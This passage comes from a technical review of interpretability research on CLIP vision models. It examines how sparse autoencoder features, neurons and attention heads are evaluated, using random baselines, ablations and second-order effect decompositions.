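| Materzyńska and colleagues | Half the dimensions of the final vector | 49.4% → 77.2% | 56.7% → 50.4% |
| Hufe and colleagues | 8 to 29 attention heads | 51.2% → 70.7% | 81.2% → 81.0% |
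| Liu and colleagues | Late heads with extreme scores | 45.6% → 82.4% | 81.5% → 80.5% |

The last two rows are averages over five models. The ordinary photographs come from all 1,000 ImageNet classes in the first row and from only 100 in the others, so the first row's results on these photographs aren't directly comparable with the others.

In each study, the researchers removed a group or a mixture, never a single unit. Liu and colleagues identified individual features that respond to text, but they suppressed whole heads, each of which has many features. The response to text also seems to be spread across heads. In one model, a head's activity traced clearly to the word "cauliflower" in one picture but not to the word "pot" in another, while a second head showed roughly the reverse. An experimenter who silenced only one of these heads could see the attack still succeed and wrongly conclude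 that the head doesn't respond to text.

The same study also tested whether the heads respond to readable words or to something that comes with them. The researchers replaced the strip of text they had added along one edge of each picture with scrambled letter shapes, a patch of texture, a solid rectangle or a blank strip, then ranked the heads again. Scrambled shapes gave almost the same ranking as real words in ViT-B/16 (a correlation of 0.98) and a similar one in the larger ViT-H/14 (0.79). So the score identifies heads that respond to the look of writing, whether or not it is readable.

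The other strips gave different results in the two models. In ViT-H/14, rankings based on strips without writing poorly predicted which heads mattered in an attack, with correlations of at most 0.175, compared with 0.35 to 0.39 for writing. In ViT-B/16, rankings based on solid and blank strips predicted this about as well as those based on real words, with correlations of around 0.55. Some of ViT-B/16's "text" heads may therefore respond to borders in general.

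## Would random units look as good?

The blank strips were a useful check on whether those heads respond to writing. Researchers can check a unit in a similar way by running the same tests on units that can't have learned the concept.

Bayes' rule shows how much a passed test is worth:

$$\frac{P(\text{learned}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{random}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{learned})}{P(\text{random})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{learned})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{random})}$$

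If 80% of units that learned a concept pass the test and only 5% of random units do, a pass multiplies the odds that a unit learned the concept by 16. If 70% of random units pass, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.14, so the test provides little evidence.

The right random baseline depends on the claim. Shuffling the labels among the images shows what score a unit would get by chance. An untrained copy of the network, with random weights, shows how much of a result comes from the architecture and the images. Even an untrained unit may have top images that look alike, since pictures of the sky, for example, are mostly blue.

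A random direction in the trained network is a tougher baseline. Its activation is a randomly weighted sum of all the neurons' activations, so it draws on what the neurons have learned. If neurons did no better than random directions, CLIP might still have learned the concepts, but we would have no reason to look for them in single neurons.

Goh and colleagues compared neurons with random directions only informally. They report a "qualitative experience" that neurons are easier to interpret, but don't count how many random directions were interpretable. That count would make their figure of 76% interpretable neurons more informative. If the same judges, without knowing which were neurons, found 60% of 50 random directions interpretable, the gap would be 16 points with a margin of error of about 18. They would then need a larger sample to show that neurons are easier to interpret.

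### What SAE studies of CLIP report

For sparse autoencoders, it helps to write the equations one feature at a time:

$$h_j=\sigma(\mathbf{w}_j^{\top}\mathbf{x}+b_j),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}=\mathbf{b}+\sum_j h_j\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

The encoder vector **w**ⱼ determines which inputs activate feature *j*, and the decoder vector **d**ⱼ is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. The function σ sets most feature activations to zero. In a TopK SAE, it keeps only the *k* largest activations for each input. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch of inputs, so *k* is the average number kept per input. A Matryoshka SAE also trains smaller subsets of its features to reconstruct **x** by themselves.

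Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on CLIP ViT-L/14. They gave each unit a monosemanticity score, the metric that Chiaburu and colleagues later used. The formula that Pach and colleagues print also divides by the number of image pairs, but their published scores are far too high for that version. The scores fit a weighted average instead:

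$$\mathrm{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde a_n\,\tilde a_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde a_n\,\tilde a_m}$$

Here $s_{nm}$ is the similarity of images *n* and *m*, measured with another image encoder, DINOv2, and *ã* is the unit's activation, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

At CLIP's last layer, the original neurons had an average score of 0.0135. Matryoshka features averaged 0.16 when the SAE had as many features as the layer had neurons, and 0.23 when it had four times as many. When the SAE had the same number of features as the layer had neurons, about 90% of the features scored higher than the original neurons.

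The neurons' score looks like it is just the average similarity of two random images. It is 0.0135 in every layer tested and hardly varies from neuron to neuron. The rescaling probably explains this. These neurons take both positive and negative values, so an ordinary image ends up near the middle of the scale. A neuron that reaches 1 on one image in 1,000, always a koala, and stays at 0.5 on all the others would score about 0.0135, the same as a neuron that responds to nothing in particular, because only one pair in a million is a pair of koalas. If the other images were at 0 instead of 0.5, the score would depend only on the koalas and could be close to 1.

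This version of the metric therefore gives higher scores to units that rarely fire, and SAEs are designed to produce such units. A fairer baseline would score random directions after setting all but their strongest activations to zero, so that they fire as rarely as SAE features.

The highest scores are even less informative. In the widest SAEs, the best feature scored 1.00 and the worst scored between −0.10 and −0.14. If a feature fires on only two images, its score is the similarity between those two, so an SAE with tens of thousands of features could easily have some at both extremes by chance.

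To compare the score with human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed people the top 16 images for each of two units and asked which set looked more focused on the same thing. The majority of three people agreed with the score in 79% of 1,000 comparisons. Agreement was only a little better than chance when the two units' scores were close, and above 90% when they were far apart. This supports the score as a measure of how alike a unit's top images look, but it doesn't test whether they look more alike than those of a random unit.

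The team also used features to steer LLaVA, a chatbot that processes images with CLIP's image encoder. When they increased a "pencil" feature and asked for a love poem, the poem gradually became about pencils. In a larger test, they gave LLaVA a white image, increased each of 1,000 features in turn and asked for one word describing what the image showed. Steering raised the similarity between that word and the feature's top images from 0.212 to 0.259. The average similarity was 0.185 between a picture and a random class name, and 0.283 between a picture and its correct name. Steering therefore moved the answers from 28% to 76% of the way between a random match and a correct one.

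These reference points make the result much easier to judge than a rise of 0.047 alone would. But CLIP also measured the similarity, and the experiment didn't include random directions for comparison. Forcing up a random direction might also move the answer towards that direction's own top images.

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, measured steering more directly by raising the activation of one feature at a time in CLIP ViT-B/32 and recording how CLIP's probabilities for 5,000 words changed. They counted a feature as steerable if it shifted probability strongly towards one or a few words. Of 12,000 features in a late layer, 1,322 (11%) were steerable, and about 100 shifted nearly all the probability to one word. A similar share of neurons was steerable.

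However, steering a quarter of the layer's features reached about 550 of the 5,000 words, while steering a quarter of its neurons reached about 50. The SAE had 64 times as many features as the layer had neurons, so this compares about 12,300 features with 192 neurons. The features may have reached more words because there were more of them, not because they were learned. Steering 12,300 random directions would show how many words that many unlearned directions can reach.

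The "neurons" in both studies are also a weak baseline, because they are individual entries of the vector that runs through the transformer, not the neurons inside its MLP blocks. Each MLP neuron has its own nonlinear function, which favors its use as a separate detector. The vector's entries don't, so we have less reason to expect each one to represent something.

### A random control in CLIP

Joseph and colleagues did score a random control in another experiment. CLIP had to tell men from women in photographs of celebrities, where hair colour can mislead it. They found SAE features that were more active on photographs of blond people and set them to zero. In the best case, this raised accuracy on CLIP's worst group from 77.78% to 81.11%. Removing random features from the same SAEs left it at 77.78% in every layer and every SAE they tried.

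The published percentages for this group are all multiples of 1/180, so the group probably has 180 photographs and the gain is six photographs. The evidence is stronger in a second version, which allowed some loss of accuracy on the other groups. In that version, the chosen features raised accuracy to 86.67% at best, and random features raised it to 78.89% at best. Each figure is the best of the same number of attempts, so picking the best layer doesn't explain the difference.

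This is good evidence that the selection found features related to the task. It doesn't show whether the SAE's features are better than random directions, because the random features came from the same trained SAE. Most SAE features are inactive on most images, and removing an inactive feature changes nothing, so a fairer comparison would use random features that are about as active on these photographs as the chosen ones.

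A baseline can also be a simpler method, rather than random units. Further training on ImageNet often makes CLIP worse at some unfamiliar kinds of picture, such as paintings and cartoons. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, reduced this damage by penalising the model for activating SAE features that the original CLIP did not activate on the same image. Average accuracy on four collections of unfamiliar pictures was 64.6%, compared with 59.1% after ordinary training. A plain penalty on any change to the image vector, with no SAE, reached 64.5%, so these averages give little reason to credit the SAE's concepts with the improvement. On wildlife-camera photographs taken in unfamiliar conditions, the SAE penalty did better, scoring 38.1 against 34.7 for the plain penalty.

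### SAEs tested on data with known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial data so that they would know which features an SAE should find. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and treated these as the true features. Each data point was a sum of about 20 of them, in varying amounts. The most common features appeared in about one point in 16, and the rarest in about one in 300,000. They then trained four types of SAE, giving each the correct number of features and the correct number active at a time.

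They measured reconstruction by the share of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{EV}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}-\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}]\|_2^2}$$

which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for an SAE that always outputs the average. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. Yet BatchTopK, JumpReLU (which learns a firing threshold for each feature) and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. TopK recovered 43%.

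An SAE can explain so much with so few features because it mostly finds the common ones. In this data, the most common 7% to 9% of features account for roughly 50% to 60% of all the times any feature is active. Rarity is only part of the reason SAEs miss features, though. When the team made all the features equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but the other three types recovered almost none while still explaining about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK closely matched only three of the 3,200 features.

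Pach and colleagues used BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on CLIP, and Ro and colleagues used BatchTopK. CLIP's activations may not resemble this data, so these SAEs didn't necessarily miss nine-tenths of CLIP's concepts. But an SAE could reconstruct CLIP's activations well and still miss most of the rarer concepts, or have features that match none of CLIP's own.

### SAEs with frozen random parts

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues turned to a different comparison. They trained ordinary SAEs on the activations of two language models, along with versions in which one part stayed random:

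- With a frozen decoder, the directions **d**ⱼ are random and never change. The SAE learns only when each feature should fire.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move during training, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.
- With a frozen encoder, the vectors **w**ⱼ are random and never change. The SAE learns the firing thresholds and the decoder.

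To measure interpretability, one copy of GPT-4o-mini described a feature from its top texts. Another copy used the description to guess which of 100 texts activated the feature, when half of them did. Across 200 random features, ordinary BatchTopK SAEs had an average score of 0.90, while soft-frozen ones had 0.87 in the paper's abstract and 0.88 in its main text. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

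The probing test picks the single feature that best separates texts with a property, such as being a positive review, from texts without it, then measures how accurately that feature classifies them. Guessing would score 0.50. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will match a property by chance.

The editing test replaces some feature values for a word such as "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit changes the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan, but leaves its answer for the language spoken there as French. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and at leaving the others unchanged, so an edit that did nothing would score 0.5.

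The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs in the middle of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google.

| Test | Ordinary | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The paper's abstract compares ordinary SAEs with frozen ones on probing (0.72 against 0.69) and editing (0.72 against 0.73). The two frozen scores come from different designs, the first with a frozen decoder and the second with a soft-frozen decoder. No single frozen design came close to the ordinary SAE on every test.

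The team ran 30 significance tests on each measure, covering two SAE types, three layers across the two models and five frozen variants. Ordinary SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 tests, and did significantly better in 21 of the probing tests and 20 of the editing tests. Each test used only three training runs, so finding no significant difference is weak evidence that two versions are equally good.

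The soft-frozen decoder accounts for many of the ties. Ordinary SAEs beat it in two of six probing tests and none of six editing tests, but they beat the fully frozen versions in 19 of 24 probing tests and 20 of 24 editing tests. The four exceptions in editing all come from one setting, where the ordinary SAE scored 0.51, barely more than an edit that does nothing.

A soft-frozen direction is also less random than its name suggests. It must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which lets it turn by up to 37 degrees. If it turns that far towards a true feature that was at right angles to it, its cosine with that feature reaches 0.6, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The soft-frozen SAE could therefore have learned a lot. When the decoder couldn't move at all, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.55.

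Even the fully frozen versions learn their other parts, and they work on the activations of a trained language model. Texts with similar activations often have related meanings, so a random encoder vector with a high threshold may pick out a sensible group. An untrained network would not provide this help. But *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that Heap and colleagues found SAEs could yield plausible automatic explanations even for language models with random weights. A plausible explanation of a feature is therefore poor evidence that the network learned it.

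Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They recommend training all three frozen versions alongside any new SAE and comparing them on each metric separately. This also makes sense for vision models, where Chiaburu and colleagues found little agreement between metrics.

### Trained and random SAEs on CLIP

In an appendix, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and random SAEs on CLIP ViT-B/32. They took existing SAEs from layers 3, 5, 7 and 9 and made a random counterpart for each, with the same architecture but no training. From each SAE they chose features that fire less than 0.1% of the time, and showed images from the 100th, 75th, 50th and 25th percentiles of each feature's activation range.

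Some trained features at layers 3 and 9 showed clearer single concepts than the random ones. Many at layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous, and the authors say the difference from random features isn't always sharp. They show the pictures but don't score them, so we can't tell how large the difference is or whether another viewer would see it. The random features came from SAEs that were random throughout, so the comparison doesn't show how CLIP versions of the three frozen designs would do.

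A simple way to score this comparison would be to show people 100 pairs of image sets and ask which set in each pair has the clearer theme. One set would come from a trained feature and the other from a random feature that fires equally often. If the two kinds of feature were equally good, the chance of people choosing the trained one 60 or more times would be only about 3%.

### Do SAEs find the same features twice?

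Another way to check an SAE is to retrain it with a different random seed, which changes its starting weights. If a feature reflects something in CLIP, rather than an accident of the SAE's training, it should probably appear again.

The evidence on this comes from language models. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on part of Llama 3 8B with different random seeds, shared only 30% of their features. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs, even at equal sparsity.

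Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if one of that SAE's decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the feature's own decoder vector. On average, features reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most reappeared in nearly all of them or in almost none. The 30% and 75% figures don't conflict, because they come from different models and SAEs of very different sizes.

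Frozen decoders should fail a reappearance test, because two sets of random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would have practically no matches at a cosine of 0.7. Soft-frozen decoders would do little better. If two directions with unrelated starting points both turned as far as they could towards the same feature, the cosine between them would be only 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6). So although SAEs with random parts can do well at probing or editing, they couldn't produce the 75% reappearance that Gerasimov and colleagues found.

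The features that reappeared also mattered more to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. The team called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. Stable features fired more than twice as often, so the team compensated by removing four times as many unstable features. Removing the stable ones still did much more damage to both measures. Unstable features more often responded to capital letters, punctuation or word fragments.

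But unstable features may still reflect real structure in the model. In GPT-2, the unstable features from one seed covered much the same region of activation space as those from another, even though few of the individual directions matched. Similarly, two people can describe the same map, one using north and east and the other using northeast and northwest. In CLIP, one SAE might divide pictures of dogs by breed and another by pose. The region for dogs would then be a finding about CLIP, while the "spaniel" feature would partly depend on the seed.

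An SAE is small compared with CLIP, so retraining it is a practical check on a feature labelled "Australia". If the feature reappears in all of ten new SAEs, we can be 95% confident that it would reappear in at least 74% of further ones. The researcher should also check that the matching features fire on the same held-out images. Even if they do, all ten SAEs may have learned the same mixture of Australia and beaches, because they were trained on the same images.

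## How much does one unit contribute to CLIP's output?

Suppose a neuron in CLIP fires on every photograph of a taxi and on nothing else. Switching it off could still leave CLIP just as good at recognising taxis. The neuron may fire at patches of the picture that later layers do not use. It may push the image vector in a direction that raises the scores for the captions "taxi", "bus" and "bicycle" equally, which leaves their ranking unchanged. Or fifty other neurons may make nearly the same contribution to the image vector.

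To find out how much a unit contributes, one has to follow its activation through the rest of the network to the image vector.

### The image vector as a sum

Because a vision transformer's layers add their outputs to a running total, Gandelsman and colleagues could write the image vector in their 2023 paper as a sum:

$$M_{\text{image}}(I)=P\,\mathbf{z}^0+\sum_{l=1}^{L}P\,\mathbf{A}^l(I)+\sum_{l=1}^{L}P\,\mathbf{F}^l(I)$$

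Here **z**⁰ is the class token's starting vector, **A**ˡ is what the attention in layer *l* adds to the class token, **F**ˡ is what the MLP block in that layer adds, and *P* is the final projection. Each term is a component's *direct effect*. The dot product of a term with a caption's vector gives that component's share of the score, before CLIP divides by the vectors' lengths. The formula leaves out layer normalization, which rescales the vectors, but the experiments account for it using the scale that the model computed for each image.

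In three OpenCLIP models, which are open reproductions of CLIP, the team replaced the direct effects of all the MLP blocks with their averages over ImageNet's validation images. In a further test, they also averaged what the attention layers copied from the class token back to itself.

| Model | Intact accuracy | MLP direct effects averaged | Class token's copies of itself averaged too |
|---|---|---|---|
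| ViT-B/16 | 70.2% | 67.0% | 67.3% |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.3% | 74.1% | 73.9% |
| ViT-H/14 | 78.0% | 76.3% | 76.3% |

Attention layers account for most of the direct effect, and nearly all of that comes from the last four. Replacing the direct effects of all the earlier attention layers with their averages hardly changed accuracy, but doing the same for the last four as well reduced it drastically.

MLP neurons may matter more than this ablation suggests, because it changes only the final sum, and the MLP blocks' real outputs still reach every later layer. Suppose a neuron in an early block adds a "taxi" vector to the patch that shows the taxi, and an attention head near the end copies that vector to the class token. In the final sum, the whole contribution counts as the head's, even though the neuron produced the vector. The last column of the table suggests that CLIP usually works this way. Nearly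 all the information that matters for classification reaches the class token from the image patches, which MLP blocks have been processing since the first layer.

A neuron's direct effect is its whole effect only in the last MLP block, because no attention layer follows. For any other neuron, a small direct effect is weak evidence of how important the neuron is.

### Three effects of one neuron

*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) describes three ways to measure what a neuron does. Let $p_i(I)$ be the neuron's activation at position *i* for image *I*, where position 0 is the class token and the others are image patches. At each position, the neuron adds $p_i(I)$**w** to the running total, where **w** is a fixed vector.

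The direct effect depends only on the activation at the class token:

$$\text{direct}(I)=p_0(I)\,P\mathbf{w}$$

The *indirect effect* is the total change in the image vector when an experimenter replaces the neuron's activation at every position with its average there, $\bar p_i$, and lets the rest of the network run:

$$\text{indirect}(I)=M_{\text{image}}(I)-M_{\text{image}}(I \mid p_i\leftarrow\bar p_i \text{ for all } i)$$

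Many researchers would call this the total effect, since it includes every route from the neuron to the output.

The *second-order effect* covers only the routes that go from the neuron through one later attention head to the output:

$$\phi(I)=\sum_{l'>l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i=0}^{K}\big(p_i(I)\,a_i^{l',h}(I)\big)\big(P\,W^{l',h}\,\mathbf{w}\big)$$

In head *h* of layer *l′*, the attention weight $a_i^{l',h}$ is the share of the class token's attention that goes to position *i*, and $W^{l',h}$ is the matrix that the head applies to whatever it copies. The first bracket varies with the image, while the second is a fixed vector apart from the rescaling by layer normalization.

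A neuron can fire strongly and contribute little because the first bracket multiplies its activation at each patch by that patch's attention weight. An activation of 10 at a patch with an attention weight of 0.01 contributes 0.1 times the fixed vector. An activation of 2 at a patch with a weight of 0.5 contributes 1 times the same vector, which is ten times as much.

The second-order effect treats the attention weights as fixed, so it misses any neuron that works by changing where the model attends. It also leaves out effects that pass through later MLP blocks. Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge both omissions.

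### Removing the same layer in two ways

To compare the measures, the 2024 study removed the effects of every neuron in layer 9 of OpenAI's ViT-B/32, again by replacing them with averages. ImageNet accuracy was 52.3% without the indirect effects and 29.6% without the second-order effects. The paper shows the intact accuracy only on a graph, but Radford and colleagues reported about 63% for this model, so the two removals lowered accuracy by roughly 11 and 34 points.

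Removing only some of the routes does more damage than removing all of them. The authors attribute this surprising result to *self-repair*, in which later parts of a network make up for a removed component. Later layers could compensate when the authors averaged the activations, because those layers ran on the altered input. Averaging the second-order effects instead changed a sum that the network had already computed, so nothing could compensate. Any repair must have come from later layers, because the authors removed all 3,072 neurons in layer 9 together, leaving none to compensate for the others.

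The gap could also arise without any component compensating for the removal, because different routes from the same neuron may oppose each other even in the intact network. If a neuron raises the score for "taxi" by 5 through attention and lowers it by 3 through a later MLP block, removing the attention route lowers the score by 5, while removing both routes lowers it by 2.

The two removals also take away different information. Replacing layer 9's activations with their averages leaves second-order effects that still vary between images, because the averages differ by position and CLIP attends to different positions in each image. Averaging the second-order effects removes this variation too. It also combines the averaged effects with other contributions that CLIP computed from layer 9's original activations. The resulting image vector may be unlike any that CLIP normally produces, which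 could lower accuracy further.

One could look for repair by recording how much each later component adds to the correct caption's score before and after averaging the neurons' activations. Components that raise the score only after the averaging would be good evidence of repair, while components that only stop lowering it would suggest cancellation.

Both results are for a whole layer, so neither measures how much one neuron contributes. The results also depend on which layer is tested. In ViT-B/32, second-order effects were largest in layers 8 to 10, just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects. In a version of ViT-L/14, removing any one layer's second-order effects did less damage, and the damage varied less from layer to layer.

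### How many images does a neuron matter for?

Gandelsman and colleagues report that each neuron's second-order effect is significant for less than 2% of images. They kept each neuron's effect for the images where it was largest, and for all other images they replaced it with its average. Accuracy hardly changed. When they instead replaced the effect only for the 100 images where it was largest, accuracy fell substantially.

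The paper doesn't explain where the 2% comes from. The 100 images would be 2% if they came from the set of about 5,000 used to compute the averages, but only 0.2% if they came from the 50,000 validation images. An appendix counts a neuron as active on an image if the length of its second-order effect is above the 98th percentile, which makes every neuron active on 2% of images by definition. The figure therefore looks like a chosen cutoff that proved sufficient, rather than an estimate of where neurons stop mattering. Plotting accuracy for cutoffs from 0.1% to 10% would show whether there is a natural boundary.

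If the cutoff was 2%, the result still shows that CLIP could classify an average image nearly as well as usual with the real effects of only about 61 of the layer's 3,072 neurons. But the 2% of images for which a neuron matters may cover more than one concept. They could be all the images in 20 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

### One direction for each neuron

A neuron's second-order effect could point in a different direction for each image, because each later head supplies its own fixed vector and the mixture changes with attention. The 2024 study tested whether a single direction would do, using the approximation

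$$\phi(I)\approx x(I)\,\mathbf{r}+\mathbf{b}$$

where **r** is the main direction in which the neuron's largest effects vary, *x(I)* is a number that depends on the image, and **b** is the average effect. The researchers replaced the effects of all the neurons in a layer with this approximation, and accuracy hardly fell.

However, in layer 9 the main direction accounted for only 48.2% of the variance in second-order effects and 11.0% of the variance in indirect effects. About half of the variance in second-order effects therefore lies in other directions. Classifying ImageNet photographs apparently doesn't require these directions, but reading text or counting objects might.

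The direction **r** lies in the space that images and captions share, so one can try to describe it in words. The study approximates it by a weighted sum of text vectors,

$$\mathbf{r}\approx\sum_{j}\gamma_j\,M_{\text{text}}(t_j)$$

in which at most *m* of the weights γ are not zero. A search repeatedly adds the text that best matches what the sum still lacks, then recalculates the weights. It chooses from the 10,000 or 30,000 commonest English words, or from about 28,000 image descriptions that ChatGPT wrote for ImageNet's classes. Unlike TEXTSPAN, it describes a single direction, not the whole range of an attention head's outputs.

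### Do the descriptions fit?

To check the descriptions, the researchers replaced the neurons' directions with the sums of text vectors and measured accuracy again. With 128 texts per neuron, accuracy came close to the original. This is weak evidence that the texts describe the neurons correctly, because ViT-B/32's image vector has 512 dimensions, and a search that can pick the best 128 of 30,000 random directions could rebuild most of almost any vector of that size. The study compares different pools of text with each other, but not with a pool of random directions. It also prints only the top four texts for each neuron, a small part of the description it tested.

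A stronger test used the descriptions to predict CLIP's mistakes. For a pair of classes such as dog and deer, the team selected the 100 neurons from layers 8 to 10 whose directions best separated the two class names. They collected the highest-weighted words from those neurons' descriptions, had a language model write scenes combining them with a dog, and had an image generator draw 100 pictures. They removed by hand any picture that contained a deer or lacked a dog.

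On average, CLIP misclassified 22.7 of the 100 pictures as "deer". Words from 100 random neurons caused 0.3 such errors, words based on indirect effects caused 6.3, and the words closest to the difference between the two class names caused 3.3. On four other pairs, the method caused 5.3 to 8.0 errors, and no baseline caused more than 5.0. So the descriptions contain information about how these neurons affect classification. But the test pools words from 100 neurons, so the method could still succeed if most of one neuron's words were wrong.

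The team also checked whether the neurons fire where the object is. They averaged the activation maps of the 200 neurons whose directions best matched a class name, and used the result to separate the object from its background. This classified 78.1% of pixels correctly, judged against hand-drawn outlines. A map of the model's raw attention, which doesn't use the class name, got 69.6%, so the neurons' directions accounted for at most a modest part of the accuracy.

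### Neurons that push towards several concepts

Many of the descriptions combine things that seem unrelated. Neuron 2914 in layer 9 pushes the image vector towards "motorhome", "yacht" and "cabriolet", and also towards a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and the neck folds of a bullmastiff. The images where it has the largest effects include cars and boats. The bullmastiff doesn't fit a single topic such as expensive transport, though limousines and yachts arguably do.

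The authors conclude that CLIP's neurons are polysemantic, although they give examples and not a count. The lists of words are weaker evidence for this than the images, because a sum of 128 texts will contain many different phrases even if the direction stands for one thing that has no common name. The images of cars and boats don't depend on which phrases were available. The adversarial pictures also suggest that some neurons mix concepts, because a scene without a deer could push CLIP towards "deer".

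### Neuron-head pairs in CLIP's ResNets

The second-order method doesn't carry over directly to the ResNets in which Goh and colleagues found the Spider-Man neuron. A ResNet applies a ReLU after each addition, so its output isn't a simple sum of what the layers added. The exception is the last step, in which several attention heads pool the final layer's neurons into the image vector. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, split this step into one contribution for each pair of a neuron and a head. The contribution of neuron *n* through head *h* is

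$$\mathbf{r}^{n,h}(I)=\Big(\sum_{i=0}^{K}a_i^h(I)\,z_{i,n}(I)\Big)\,\mathbf{v}^{n,h}$$

where $z_{i,n}$ is the neuron's activation at position *i*, including a learned adjustment for the position, and $\mathbf{v}^{n,h}$ is a fixed vector. Adding up all the pairs gives the image vector. Unlike Goh and colleagues' approximation of this step, the sum is exact once the attention weights are known.

In RN50x16, replacing each pair's contribution with its best single direction left accuracy at 70.7%, the same as in the intact model. This follows from the formula, although the paper presents it as a finding. The bracket is one number and the vector never changes, so a pair's contribution always lies along the same direction. The results for whole neurons are more informative, because a neuron's contribution sums over 48 heads, each with a different vector. Using one direction per neuron gave only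 66.9%, while two gave 69.0% and four gave 70.0%. In the larger RN50x64, one direction per neuron gave 71.0%, compared with 73.9% for the intact model.

The contributions are also concentrated in a minority of pairs. Keeping the top 20% of pairs, ranked by the size of their contributions on 1,000 images, and replacing the other pairs' contributions with their averages lowered accuracy on other images by only about 5 points. Keeping the top 10% of pairs gave an accuracy nearly 38 points higher than keeping the top 10% of neurons. Both options keep about 14,700 of the 147,456 pairs, but choosing whole neurons means taking pairs in blocks of 48. Choosing pairs individually should therefore give at least somewhat higher accuracy if the ranking is any good. A gap of 38 points suggests that an important neuron typically makes most of its contribution through a few heads.

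This matters for labels because a neuron may do different things through different heads. Neuron 624 contributes most to pictures of butterflies, but its pair with head 21 contributes most to pictures of clothing with butterflies on it. The search for words returned "butterfly", "roses" (with a negative weight) and "grizzlies", but nothing about clothing. The authors used ChatGPT to compare the top images for six randomly selected neurons and found several similar cases in each. Some of these could be chance resemblances, since there were 48 heads to search per neuron.

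Pairs are still often polysemantic. The paper reports that far more pairs than neurons have top images that resemble one another, but there are 48 times as many pairs, so a comparison of percentages would be more useful. A dataset of car photographs gives better evidence that some pairs track a concept. The contributions of the five pairs that best matched "yellow" had an average correlation of 0.85 with the dataset's labels. The average for "convertible" was 0.71.

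The paper also found fewer than 18 neurons that seem to mainly influence attention. Setting one of them to zero changes how much the class token attends to the last image position, which normally receives a very large share. The formula for pairs treats attention as fixed, so it leaves out this effect. A neuron with a small contribution in this kind of decomposition may therefore still be important.

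### When strong activation means little contribution

For sparse autoencoder features, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, estimate how much a caption's score would fall if a feature's activation were set to zero. They multiply the activation by the score's gradient, the rate at which the score changes as the activation rises. If we leave out layer normalization, their estimate for feature *j* is

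$$R_j\approx\frac{a_j\,\|\mathbf{v}_j\|}{\|\mathbf{x}\|}\Big(\cos(\mathbf{v}_j,\mathbf{t})-y\cos(\mathbf{v}_j,\mathbf{x})\Big)$$

where $a_j$ is the activation, $\mathbf{v}_j$ is the vector that the feature adds to the image vector **x**, **t** is the caption's vector and *y* is the current score. The activation is only one factor. If the bracket is zero, the feature contributes nothing however strongly it fires.

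The subtraction is needed because CLIP's score depends on the image vector's direction, not its length. Suppose the score is 0.25, and a feature's vector has a cosine of 0.10 with the caption and 0.50 with the image. The bracket is then 0.10 − (0.25 × 0.50) = −0.025. The feature points slightly towards the caption, but it lowers the score because it moves the image vector more strongly in other directions.

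To test the estimate, the team trained SAEs on the last layer of several CLIP models, then deleted the ten features that seemed most important for each image, one at a time. In ViT-L/14, the average score over the deletions was about 17 (on a scale where a cosine similarity of 1 is 100) when they ranked features by the estimate, between 19 and 22 when they ranked them by activation, and about 25 when they deleted active features at random. Activation is therefore a useful guide to importance, but clearly worse than the estimate. In the two largest models, deleting the single most active feature did less than expected to lower the score, which suggests that some very active features contribute nothing to the correct caption or even count against it.

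Importance has to be estimated on relevant images. When the team averaged importance over random images instead of images of the class in question, all the methods that rely on example images did much worse. A feature crucial for recognising taxis may contribute almost nothing on average across ImageNet.

Most of the 17,455 features that fired often enough to analyse in ViT-L/14 had top images with little in common. But features with stronger top activations tended to have more similar top images (a correlation of 0.75). If features that activate more strongly also contribute more, a count of interpretable features would understate how much of CLIP's output people can understand. Reporting the share of total contribution that comes from interpretable features would help settle this.

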